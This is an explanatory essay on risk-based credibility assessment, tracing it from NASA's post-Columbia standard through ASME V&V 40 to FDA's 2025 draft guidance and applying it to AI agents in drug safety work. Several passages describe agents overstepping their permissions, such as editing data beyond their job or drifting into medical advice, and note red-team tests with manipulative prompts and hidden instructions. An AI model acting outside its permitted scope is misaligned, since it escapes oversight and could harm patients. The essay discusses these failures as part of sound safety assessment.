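# Risk-based credibility assessment for AI agents: context of use, model influence and decision consequence

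## How regulators decide how much evidence a model needs

Risk-based credibility assessment is a method for deciding how much evidence a computer model needs before people rely on it for a decision. Engineers developed it for simulations, such as a calculation of the stress in an artificial hip, and regulators of medical products later adopted it. The assessor first defines the model's job, then rates how much the decision will depend on the model's output (the model's influence) and how bad the harm would be if the decision were wrong (the decision's consequence). The higher these ratings, the more evidence the model needs.

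The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and many medical devices before they go on sale, proposed the method for AI models in January 2025. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is a draft guidance, a set of recommendations published for comment that binds neither companies nor the agency. It covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. Under this approach, no single accuracy score makes a model good enough. In *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, Henderson describes one algorithm used for two jobs. Light internal checks might be enough if the algorithm flags oddities in a factory for a person to review, but a clinical safety claim based on its output would need a full assessment with independent review.

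### From the Columbia accident to AI

The history starts with the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia in 2003. Insulating foam struck the left wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return to Earth, killing the crew of seven. While Columbia was still in orbit, engineers had estimated the damage with a program called Crater. *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations*, by Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues, describes the accident investigators' findings on that estimate.

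Engineers on the Apollo programme first used the program Crater to predict damage from micrometeoroids. Between 1979 and 1985, engineers adapted it to the tiles on the shuttle's underside. Within its validated range, meaning the impacts they had checked it against, Crater overestimated damage, which is safer than underestimating it. Nobody knew how precise it was outside that range. Engineers estimated that the foam that hit Columbia was 400 times larger than the validated range allowed. The person who ran the analysis had formal training on the program but had used it only twice before.

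The Crater model predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers expected milder damage because the model had overpredicted damage in tests with small projectiles and did not account for the tile's denser lower layer. They relied mainly on judgement and experience to assess the carbon panels on the wing's leading edge, where the foam had in fact broken through. The managers who had to decide what to do never got a full account of the analysis's assumptions and uncertainties. Better equations would not have fixed all of this, because NASA had no settled way for an engineer to tell a manager how far to trust a simulation for the decision at hand.

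The problem did not go away immediately. In July 2005, a panel that NASA's administrator had appointed to check the repairs reported that the agency had spent tens of millions of dollars on new models for returning the shuttle to flight without a formal development plan. The panel also found that NASA had designed five linked classes of model largely without considering how they depended on one another. When models are linked, uncertainty in one feeds into the next and compounds.

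By then NASA had begun work on a standard, and its chief engineer issued the permanent version, NASA-STD-7009, on 11 July 2008. Zang, Barth and colleagues write in *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice* that its primary goal is to ensure that the credibility of simulation results is "properly conveyed to those making critical decisions". The drafting team looked for an existing standard to copy but found that no federal agency had one for models and simulations. Other bodies had published plenty of guidance, but it was mostly about building models and contained no requirements. The team wrote 49 requirements that focused on documentation and reporting, and left technical methods to each discipline. An engineer with no estimate of a result's uncertainty could comply by stating clearly that none was available.

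The standard also introduced the pairing of model influence and decision consequence that the later documents depend on. Reviewers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had asked the drafters to clarify which models it covered. The drafters responded with a grid that plotted the influence of a model's results, from negligible to controlling, against the consequence of a poor decision, from negligible to catastrophic. The standard applied to models that rated high on both but not to those that rated low on either, and managers had discretion over the rest.

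Adoption of NASA's standard was slower than its backers hoped. Zang and colleagues describe resistance to the paperwork and to the scale on which teams had to score a result's credibility, even though the agency's leaders supported the standard. The extra work looks modest in the examples they cite. Lockheed Martin estimated that the standard would add a few per cent to its modelling costs on the Orion spacecraft, and an engineer on the Ares I-X test rocket needed about a day to read it, carry out the assessments and prepare a briefing. NASA still maintains the standard, and the 2024 version, *Standard for Models and Simulations*, has 43 requirements, which bind a project only where NASA's programmes or contracts adopt them.

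Medical device engineers already knew how to do verification, which tests how well a program solves its underlying mathematics, and validation, which tests how well the results match the real world. But they lacked guidance on whether they had done enough of either, according to a 2018 conference abstract from NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation. FDA had issued guidance in 2016 on how to report a modelling study, according to ASME's *An Emerging Regulatory Framework for Medical Device Simulation*, but a well-reported study can still be too weak for the decision it supports.

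The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) released its V&V 40 standard in November 2018, after device developers and regulators had worked on it together (Morrison, Pendy and colleagues, 2018). The standard, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), ties the credibility a model needs to how much people rely on it as evidence and to the consequences of a wrong decision. ASME used these two factors, influence and consequence, to decide how much evidence a model needs, whereas NASA had used them to decide whether its standard applied to a model at all. By 2022, *Verification and Validation of in silico Models for Biomedical Implantable Devices* (Petrini, Pennati and Fotiadis, 2022) treated a risk-informed case for credibility as the normal expectation for any computational model used to assess a device.

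In November 2023, FDA issued its own guidance on the subject, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. It covers how a company should show that a simulation is credible, whereas the 2016 document covered how to describe a simulation to the agency.

Drugs came next, and the models used there were increasingly AI models. FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the agency's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. A discussion paper that FDA published in May 2023 drew over 800 comments. The draft of January 2025 drew on both the submissions and the comments.

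FDA states that it took three high-level ideas from V&V 40, namely the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk. These make up the first three of FDA's seven steps. ASME wrote V&V 40 for physics-based models, which compute results from known laws, such as those governing stress in metal. Most AI models in drug development learn from data instead, and FDA lists the problems this can cause. The training data may not represent the patients. People may find it hard to work out how the model reached a conclusion or to quantify its uncertainty. Performance may also change when inputs differ from the training data, a problem known as data drift. FDA therefore kept ASME's way of rating how much evidence a model needs but wrote its own account of what that evidence should be. This assumes that the rating works the same way for every kind of model, which seems reasonable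 for a model that sorts patients or measures vials.

### The terms and the seven steps

The question of interest is the specific question, decision or concern the model helps to settle. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. FDA asks companies to describe in detail what they will model and how they will use the outputs, and to state whether they will also use other information, such as animal or clinical studies, to answer the question.

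Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to the decision relative to the other evidence. A company can therefore lower it by adding an independent test, without changing the software. Decision consequence is how significant the harm would be if the decision were wrong. FDA recommends that companies consider both how severe and how probable the harm could be. They are to leave the model out of this rating, because the consequence of a wrong decision is the same however the decision was made.

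Model risk is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. Companies rate it by considering influence and consequence together. FDA distinguishes it from any risk intrinsic to the model, so a very accurate model can carry more model risk than a crude one if more depends on its output, such as a person's life. Other kinds of risk, including cybersecurity, are outside the guidance, though FDA tells companies to consider them. Credibility is trust in a model's performance for one context of use, and a company establishes it by collecting evidence. A model can't be called credible in general, because evidence that justifies trust in one context may do little to justify it in another.

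FDA arranges the work in seven steps:

1. Define the question of interest.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence that bears on the question.
3. Assess the model risk by rating influence and consequence independently and combining them in a matrix.
4. Develop a plan to establish the model's credibility, with more demanding activities for higher risk.
5. Execute the plan, preferably after discussing it with FDA.
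6. Document the results and discuss any deviations from the plan.
7. Determine whether the model is adequate for its context of use, and revise the model, the safeguards or the use if it is not.

The first three steps fix how much a company has to show, and the other four are about showing it.

### Two worked examples

The FDA illustrates steps 1 to 3 with two hypothetical drugs. Drug A is still in development and can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose, although the data showed that some were at low risk. The sponsor, the company responsible for the trial, now wants to send low-risk participants home and monitor them there.

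The question of interest is which participants count as low risk and do not need monitoring in hospital. The sponsor proposes an AI model whose role is to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values and sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups. The model's scope is as wide as possible because the sponsor will use nothing else to decide who stays in hospital for monitoring. Role and scope together make up the context of use.

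In step 3, model influence is high because the decision depends solely on the model's output. Decision consequence is also high because a participant whom the sponsor wrongly sends home could have a life-threatening reaction away from proper treatment. Together, these ratings make model risk high.

Drug B is an injection already sold in multi-dose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to check the fill level of every vial from images. FDA phrases the question of interest as "Do vials of Drug B meet established fill volume specifications?" The model's role is to detect deviations in volume. Its scope is limited because the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch before release.

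A badly filled vial can lead to a medication error, because a nurse may be unable to draw out the labelled amount or may pool several vials to make up one dose. FDA therefore rates the decision consequence as high. It rates the model influence as low because of the batch measurements. Together, the two ratings give a medium model risk.

The consequence is high in both cases, so the difference in risk comes entirely from the other evidence. If the manufacturer of Drug B dropped its batch measurements, the same AI system inspecting the same vials would be high risk. This dependence on other evidence is the method's most useful feature for companies, because they can nearly always add a second source of evidence, even though they often cannot make a decision less serious.

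The low rating for Drug B is open to some doubt, though. Measuring a sample will catch a filling machine that runs short all day, but it will probably miss a single underfilled vial. If it does, the AI system is the only check described for that vial. The model's influence is therefore low if the decision is whether to release a batch, but much higher if the decision is whether a particular vial is fit to use. FDA's question of interest refers to "vials" and could mean either. FDA acknowledges that rating model risk takes expertise and judgement from both the company and the agency. In this example, much of that judgement goes into framing the decision before the risk is rated.

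FDA stops both examples at step 3 because, it says, the right evidence depends on the details of the development programme. The examples therefore show that the Drug A model needs stronger evidence than the Drug B model, but not how much stronger.

### Scope and status of the draft

The draft guidance covers AI models that produce information or data to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It applies to animal studies, clinical trials, manufacturing and the monitoring of side effects after sale. FDA counts actions that companies take to comply with its rules as regulatory decisions, so the guidance covers an inspection system on a production line.

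FDA's guidance excludes AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI that a company uses for operational efficiency, such as managing internal workflows, allocating resources or drafting a regulatory submission, as long as the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. An AI tool that only tidies the prose of a study report is plainly outside the guidance, but one that also selects which laboratory values go into the report is arguably covered, even though a company might describe both uses as drafting.

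As of early December 2026, the document is still a draft, and its comment period closed in April 2025. FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents*, which lists the drug guidances issued in 2026 up to 20 October, doesn't include a final version, and no news of one has appeared since. FDA did issue a final guideline on model-informed drug development in June, so it is still completing documents on modelling. In January 2026, FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for good AI practice in drug development, which are also non-binding.

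It is hard to guess when a final version of the 2025 draft might come. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh, have left, though the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, has called AI a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as the contact at FDA's drug centre, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. The final version may also use different terminology, since FDA (2026) now writes "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence" under a presidential order.

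### From models to agents

In FDA's two examples, the AI model only labels a participant low risk or flags a vial. A person or another system then sends the participant home or pulls the vial off the line. FDA's definition of AI also covers systems that do more, since it includes decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", but the seven steps concern models that supply information or data.

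An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools that change things outside it. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A told an agent to arrange the monitoring for tomorrow's participants. The agent might look up their laboratory results, sort the participants by risk, cancel the hospital beds of those it judged safe, book nurses to visit them and send them instructions for going home. The sorting is the same task as before, but if the agent wrongly judged a participant safe, it would now cancel that participant's bed, possibly before any person had seen the label.

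FDA already uses agents of this general kind internally. In December 2025 it announced that it was making agentic AI available to all its employees for multi-step tasks. Use is voluntary, and human oversight is built in. FDA defines agentic AI by its "planning, reasoning, and executing multi-step actions". The uses Bilodeau lists include support for inspections and premarket product reviews. The draft guidance does not cover these tools, because FDA addresses it to companies and other outside parties, not its own staff.

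The method's terms fit the Drug A agent less neatly than they fitted the Drug A model. It is unclear which of the agent's steps is the decision to rate, or what other evidence its judgement should be weighed against when the agent gathered the evidence itself. Its steps also feed into one another, as the shuttle models did, and Zang and colleagues acknowledge that NASA's credibility scale handled linked models poorly. These problems do not prove that the method fails for agents, since somebody still has to decide whether to trust an agent with its job. It is still unsettled whether the method can be used to determine how much evidence an agent needs before deployment on a given task, and which of the method's assumptions fail as autonomy grows, that is, as the agent does more without a person deciding or approving each step.

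## Context of use and the open-ended work of agents

Someone has to write down an agent's context of use, meaning its role and scope, before anyone can rate how much a decision depends on the agent. FDA uses "role" to mean what the model produces and what people do with the output, and "scope" to mean how far the output alone settles the question.

### How context of use differs from related terms

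A drug company, for example, receives reports of side effects from patients and doctors. US rules give it 15 days to send FDA any report of a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, so the question of interest is which reports its safety specialists should read first. The company would face this question even if it used no software. One way to answer it is to use a model whose role is to score each report for seriousness so that the reports can be put in order. The model's scope is small if specialists read every report anyway and large if they read only the top of the list, so the context of use differs between these arrangements even though the question is the same.

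A context of use also differs from a device's intended use, which is a legal term. In US law, the intended use is what the seller means people to use the product for, and regulators infer it from labels, advertising and other evidence. It helps determine whether software counts as a medical device, a question FDA's draft guidance does not cover. Under the EU's AI Act, most duties apply only to high-risk systems, and a system's intended use partly determines whether it is high-risk. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), it is still unsettled whether a provider's own statement of that use is enough, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use the agent.

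Engineers of automated vehicles use a related idea, the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions a self-driving system is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. It describes the system's surroundings, whereas a context of use describes a job. The conditions can include rules as well as physical facts. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that can cross a crowded corridor, but hospital policy forbids it to do so at certain hours. If the robot enters the corridor during those hours, every guarantee that depends on the domain no longer holds.

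Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, apply this idea to agents at banks and similar firms. An agent can do many more things than a car, so they add other limits. They write the scope of a deployment D as:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

Here T is how independently the agent acts, O is the operational design domain, A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls that contain it. A firm's claim that the agent is reliable holds only while the agent operates within every part of this combination. A context of use for an agent needs most of this information, plus the question the agent is helping to answer.

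### Why credibility belongs to a use

Suppose the scoring model recognises 95 of every 100 serious reports. If specialists read the whole list, the other five wait a little longer. If the company closes low-scoring reports unread, it misses those five entirely. The same test result may be good enough for the first use but is plainly too weak for the second.

The inputs matter as well. A company might test the model on reports from doctors, who name the drug and describe the reaction in medical terms, and then run it on complaints that patients post on social media. The model's role would be the same, but the test would be weak evidence of how well the model performs that role on patients' posts.

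The same reasoning applies to agents, and their access makes the differences larger. Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent with read-only access in a test environment carries a different risk from the same product with credentials for live systems. They therefore attach their reliability claim to one deployment, identified by its model version, tools, credentials, operating environment and accountable owner, among other things.

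Because credibility is assessed for a particular use, a company that cannot gather enough evidence can also change the use, as step 7 of FDA's method allows. ASME's *V&V for Computational Modeling for Medical Devices*, a set of slides from the committee that wrote the V&V 40 standard, gives the same advice. Changing the use might mean claiming less for the results of a heart valve simulation, while for an agent it usually means removing tools or adding approvals.

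### What the method assumes about the use

The method works only if the company defines the use before gathering evidence, the use is narrow enough for a sample of cases to represent it, and the system stays within it. A camera that checks vials easily meets these conditions, but an agent might not, because it chooses its own sub-tasks and tools and decides when to stop.

A company can define a system's use in advance only if it knows what people will ask the system to do. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the general-purpose design of agents makes this hard. But *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates general-purpose agents, which have broad tools and open-ended tasks, from domain-specific ones, such as an airline's support agent that can look up tickets and issue refunds but cannot browse the internet. The airline can write down this agent's use before testing it.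 It knows which tools are available, though not which ones the agent will call for a given customer.

Even then, the use can change later. Hsu and colleagues describe shared platforms on which a firm's staff build their own agents. Stripe's platform connects one agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, and teams there continuously create and modify agents. On such platforms, an agent's tools can differ from session to session. A deployment that had clear limits when the firm tested it can lose them when somebody adds a tool, even if nobody decided to widen the use.

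A tester samples reports rather than sequences of tool choices, so the number of possible sequences exaggerates the difficulty of sampling. An agent that takes 20 steps and can pick any of ten tools at each one has 10²⁰ possible sequences, and even with five tools and eight steps there are about 390,000. In each run, meaning one complete attempt at the task from instruction to final action, the agent takes whatever route it would take in normal use. It may search a database once for one report and nine times for another, so the tester should repeat runs on the same report to see how much the results vary.

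The tester does need to judge whole runs. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, describes a system that ranks hospitals as sites for a clinical trial. One component correctly reads the trial's requirements and another correctly retrieves past enrolment figures, but the ranking can still be misleading if the hand-off between them leaves out each hospital's current capacity. Testing the components separately would miss this error.

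Deciding which cases to sample is harder. For an agent that triages side-effect reports, the company can sample from the thousands of old reports it has, since the agent will receive more of the same kind, but an assistant that accepts any request has no comparable population. FDA acknowledged a version of this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Digital Health Insights, the agency wrote that methods developed for software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs may not suit devices built on generative AI.

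The assumption that the system stays within its context of use changes the most. A conventional model only turns inputs into an output, so it can't leave its role. People can use it outside its tested range, as engineers did with the Crater program before the loss of Columbia, but an agent can leave its role by itself. *Mozi* (2026), on drug-discovery agents, gives the example of a literature-search agent, which should not be able to start resource-intensive simulations or overwrite experimental data. Yet standard language-model agents choose from every action open to them and often cross such boundaries.

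Burugupalli and colleagues therefore distinguish nominal autonomy, the actions that the planned workflow permits, from effective autonomy, the actions the agent could plausibly take if a control failed or an attacker got in. Effective autonomy depends heavily on the agent's permissions, meaning the tools, data and actions it can technically use. If the written context of use says that an agent only reads records but its account can delete them, the description seriously understates the agent's effective autonomy. The company has to enforce the limits in the context of use and test that the agent stays within them.

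### A context of use for a triage agent

The table below sets out a context of use for an agent that triages reports of side effects. The company and all the numbers are hypothetical. The last column shows whether a conventional model that only scored each report would need the same line.

| Line | What the company writes | Needed for a scoring model? |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Which new reports should a safety specialist read first? | Yes |
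| Role | The agent reads each report, looks for duplicates, rates seriousness and puts the report in an urgent, routine or incomplete queue. | Yes, for the rating |
| Scope and other evidence | The agent affects only the reading order. Specialists read every original report and make every reporting decision. | Yes |
| Reports covered | Reports in English from patients and health professionals about three tablets already on sale. | Yes |
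| Data sources | The report, the safety database and the current product labels. No web search. | Partly: a scoring model has fixed inputs and looks nothing up |
| Permissions | Read access to the data sources. Write access to the queue field only. One message per reporter, from four approved texts: three ask for a missing detail and one tells the reporter to seek urgent care. | No |
| Prohibited actions | Closing, merging, editing or deleting reports. Writing free text to reporters. Starting other agents. | No |
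| Limits on steps | At most 12 tool calls and five minutes per report. | No |
| Review | Specialists read urgent reports the same day and all others within three working days. They see the agent's searches beside each report. | Partly: a scoring model has no searches to show |
| When the agent must stop | It stops and marks the report urgent if the report mentions a death, if two records conflict, if a tool fails twice, if the report contains instructions aimed at the agent, or if it reaches a step limit. | No |
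| When the company switches it off | After any change to the model, tools or credentials, until the company has retested it. Also if specialists move more than 2 in 100 routine reports to the urgent queue in any week. | Partly: a scoring model has no tools or credentials |

Most of the new lines are needed because the agent acts, whereas a scoring model has no tools to list or steps to limit and stops after one output. Burugupalli and colleagues include several of these lines in their minimum statement, including permitted data sources, prohibited actions, escalation points and assumptions about human oversight. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026) similarly suggests that fact sheets for medical models could list an agent's tools, permissions and known failure modes.

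A company can check many of these lines before anything goes wrong. Hsu and colleagues would count a claim about permitted actions as false if the agent's credentials allow any action outside the list, even if the agent has never tried it. For the triage agent, a tester could log in with the agent's account and try to delete a test report.

The review line needs particular care. If the agent searches for duplicates under a misspelled drug name and finds none, its conclusion will look normal. Burugupalli and colleagues warn that a reviewer at the end of a process may reject an implausible result but miss an earlier omission that the screen does not show, so the specialists in the example see the searches. FDA already tells companies to test the person and the model as a team when a person is involved, so a scoring model would also need a review line, but a shorter one.

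The triage agent's work appears to fall within FDA's draft guidance, which lists processing side-effect information for reporting as an example of AI use. However, FDA does not generally receive a company's procedures for this work in advance. The company keeps them and shows them on request, for instance during an inspection. An inspector might therefore be the first outsider to read the context of use, long after the agent has started work.

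### UpDoc's insulin software

UpDoc, software that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin, shows how a company can keep a context of use narrow by design. FDA (2025) cleared it on 23 December (K253281) because it found UpDoc substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an existing insulin calculator. The clearance therefore did not apply the seven-step method, but the published documents define UpDoc's role and its limits in much the same way.

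People often describe UpDoc as a conversational language model around a fixed dosing protocol. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* confirms the part about dosing. For each patient, a clinician sets the insulin type, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood glucose target. The software computes its instructions from those settings. It has a Conversation Service, called UpDoc Agent, and a separate Clinical Service. The protocol is "fixed" in that the dosing logic is deterministic, so the same data and settings always give the same dose, but a clinician can change the settings.

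The device's use of a language model is harder to confirm, because FDA's documents mention voice and chat but never a language model. The claim comes from the company, which announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared medical software to use language models with patients, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, an analysis by the consultancy Innolitics, points to a patent in which a language model gathers structured data and a separate clinical algorithm contains the dosing logic. However, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. The company's account is probably right, since it fits both the patent and the clearance, but the patent does not prove that the product FDA reviewed contains a language model.

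Patients can use the conversation only to enter glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken, and to receive their instructions. According to the company's summary, which FDA published with the clearance letter, UpDoc does not interpret or diagnose symptoms. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's protocol does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. It can't change a dose by more than 20 per cent at a time unless the clinician sets a different limit.

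The company did no clinical testing. It submitted software, cybersecurity and usability tests, which is limited evidence for a product that tells people how much insulin to take. This is easier to defend because the conversation has a narrow role and plays no part in setting the dosing rule. But if the software recorded a spoken glucose reading incorrectly, a correct rule would still produce a wrong dose, and FDA's decision summary gives no error rate for turning speech into data.

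### The cost of a narrow use

UpDoc's lock also shows what companies give up by narrowing a use. The software stops when it encounters an unexpected symptom, whereas a nurse would ask more questions. Much of the appeal of agents is that nobody has to list the work in advance, and a long list of permissions and stopping rules removes some of that advantage. The 18 specialists whom Burugupalli and colleagues interviewed thought agents best suited to structured, observable and well-governed processes. Ordinary software also handles those processes best, so it is fair to ask why a company would use an agent for them.

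One answer is that an agent with narrow permissions may still have to handle messy material. The triage agent is allowed to do very little, but it has to make sense of misspelled drug names, vague dates and reports that describe two patients, all of which fixed rules handle badly.

A company can also start with a narrow use and widen it in stages as evidence accumulates. With UpDoc's clearance, FDA approved a plan that lets the company make certain changes without a new submission, including adding new insulin products, other ways to enter data and extra dosing features such as carbohydrate counting. Every change must pass all the automated tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the company can't use the plan to let the conversational part of the product set the dose. A major change in intended use would still need a new submission.

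Widening an agent's use in stages works only if the evidence from one stage is relevant to the next. Suppose the triage agent has ordered the queue well for six months, and the company now wants it to merge duplicate reports. Its record on ordering is little evidence of how well it will merge, and a mistaken merge could hide a second patient's reaction. The company would do better to let the agent propose merges while specialists continue to decide, and then compare its proposals with their decisions. It would then have evidence about merging before it grants the permission.

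This reply to the objection seems good for recurring work. It is weaker for a general assistant that receives a different request every hour, because the assistant never builds up much of a record on any one task. The alternative for such systems is to test general competence, as examiners do with doctors, which largely means giving up on defining a single use.

### How a conversation leaves its scope

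An agent can also move outside its context of use gradually, without taking any forbidden action. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper considers this in conversations with patients, and separates information that directs no action, such as a heart disease risk score, from information that does, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that a tool might begin with general information and become more directive as the conversation continues.

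Suppose the company let the triage agent write its own messages. The agent asks a patient when a rash began. The patient answers, mentions that their lips are swelling and asks whether to take the next tablet. The agent could reply that the label lists rash as a side effect, which is general information. It could add that swollen lips can be a sign of a severe allergic reaction, which is still information but concerns this patient. If it then wrote that people with these symptoms usually skip the next dose, it would in effect be giving medical advice. Each reply follows naturally from the one before, and none requires any permission beyond sending messages.

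According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), FDA believes an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive.

FDA is therefore considering whether to judge the risk of such products across realistic multi-turn conversations, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes. A test that grades replies one at a time could pass every message in the rash example, because the problem is where the conversation ends up. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists the tests FDA has in mind for checking that a system stays within scope. Testers would try to push the system out of its role with manipulative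 prompts, hidden instructions and emotional pressure, and check whether it drifts over many turns.

Refusing too much would also be a failure. A triage agent that ignored the swollen lips because medical advice is outside its scope would be dangerous. The example in the table therefore includes an approved message telling the reporter to seek urgent care, much as UpDoc does when it locks.

Realistic test conversations are hard to write before release, because the company has to guess how people will talk to the system, and users have their own purposes. Mondaq reports that when FDA's outside advisers discussed a hypothetical language-model therapist for depression in November 2025, the risks they raised included use outside the device's intended purpose and outside the settings in which the company had validated it. Test conversations based on records from supervised use would probably be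 more realistic than ones the company invents, which is another reason to start with a narrow use.

Agents can drift in the same way when they are not talking to anyone. While looking for duplicates, the triage agent might find an obvious typing error in the safety database, and correcting it would seem helpful. Burugupalli and colleagues treat the whole sequence of an agent's steps, as well as its final output, as something to validate. A tester could plant such errors to see what the agent does. If it tries to correct them, its permissions should block the change, and the company would learn from the logged attempt that the agent does not reliably keep to its job.

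## Model influence and autonomy

Once a company has written down an agent's context of use, it can rate how much the decision depends on the agent. Model influence is the model's share of the evidence for that decision, so it can change without any change to the model.

### Influence as a share of the evidence

FDA does not explain how to calculate the share. In its two worked examples, influence is high for the Drug A model, whose output is the only basis for the decision, and low for the Drug B camera system, which is used alongside batch measurements. Companies have to use their own judgement for cases in between.

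A sponsor can judge model influence more precisely by estimating how often the decision would change if the model's output changed. Suppose the sponsor of Drug A swapped some of the model's labels in a set of practice cases. If staff followed the swapped label every time, the model would in practice be deciding alone, even if the written procedure also told staff to consult the participant's history. The model would have no influence if the swaps never changed what staff did.

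A randomised trial in ordinary clinical practice offers a rough measurement of this kind. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. The researchers conclude that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. By the same reasoning, the chatbot had little influence on what they wrote, though similar notes don't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong answer.

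If the evidence for a model is too weak for its risk, the first remedy FDA lists is to reduce the model's influence by adding other types of evidence. Suppose the Drug A model wrongly labels 5 of every 100 high-risk participants as low risk. The sponsor adds a blood test that misses 10 of every 100, and sends participants home only if both the model and the test put them at low risk. If their errors are independent, 0.5 of every 100 high-risk participants go home by mistake. But the model and the test may tend to miss the same people. If the test misses half of the participants the model misses, 2.5 of every 100 go home by mistake, five times as many.

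How much a second source helps depends mostly on whether it fails in different cases from the first. A second AI model trained on the same records adds less than it seems to, and so does an agent's own summary of the evidence it collected.

### How influence differs from autonomy

The Drug A model has almost no autonomy, because it only produces a label and a person sends the participant home. Its influence is still high, because that person has no other information on which to base the decision.

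The agent that triages side-effect reports is the reverse case. It moves each report into a queue without asking anyone, so it has a good deal of autonomy over the queue. But specialists read every original report before deciding what to send to FDA, so the agent has little influence on those decisions. It has almost total influence on the order in which they read the reports, which is another reason to define the question of interest before rating anything.

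Published scales of agent autonomy do not measure influence. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An observer can watch the agent and stop it but does not approve its steps. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a scale from 1 to 10, with low scores for agents that appear to follow explicit human instructions and high scores for agents that operate independently. Anthropic's model Claude gave separate autonomy and risk scores to each of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents.

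The risk and autonomy scores often diverged. Calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while calls that automatically sent meeting reminders averaged 1.7 and 7.6. Claude saw each call in isolation, and Anthropic acknowledges that a human may later review the work of an agent that looks autonomous in this data, and that Anthropic cannot observe this review. The model's influence could therefore be high or low even when the autonomy score is 8.

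### What a human reviewer adds

Companies often argue that a model has low influence because a person reviews its output. On this view, the reviewer's judgement counts as other evidence, much as the batch measurements do for Drug B. The argument is reasonable if the reviewer has independent information and uses it. For example, a nurse adds new information to the decision if they read a participant's laboratory values before seeing the model's label, but very little if they see only a list of labels and an "approve" button.

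A simple formula gives the value of the review:

chance that a wrong output stands = error rate × chance that the reviewer misses the error

Two review arrangements could look identical in a written procedure but let through different numbers of errors. If 5 per cent of outputs are wrong and the reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, 2 per cent of outputs remain wrong after review. If the reviewer catches only 20 per cent, 4 per cent remain wrong, which is not much better than no review.

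The formula slightly overstates the benefit of review, because reviewers also overturn correct outputs. If the weaker reviewer wrongly overturns 1 in every 100 correct outputs, that adds 0.95 per cent of wrong decisions to the 4 per cent that stand. The total is 4.95 per cent, barely below the 5 per cent expected without review. The catch rate also has to be measured on errors the system actually makes, because a reviewer who spots an absurd dose every time may still miss a plausible but wrong one.

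### How often people catch errors

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors scored about 73 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, against about 85 per cent for the other half.

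The score is an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three flawed ones was probably larger. The trial was small, and written cases are a limited guide to clinical work. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* makes the same point about most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis. Still, the errors misled these doctors even though they had recently learned to question AI output.

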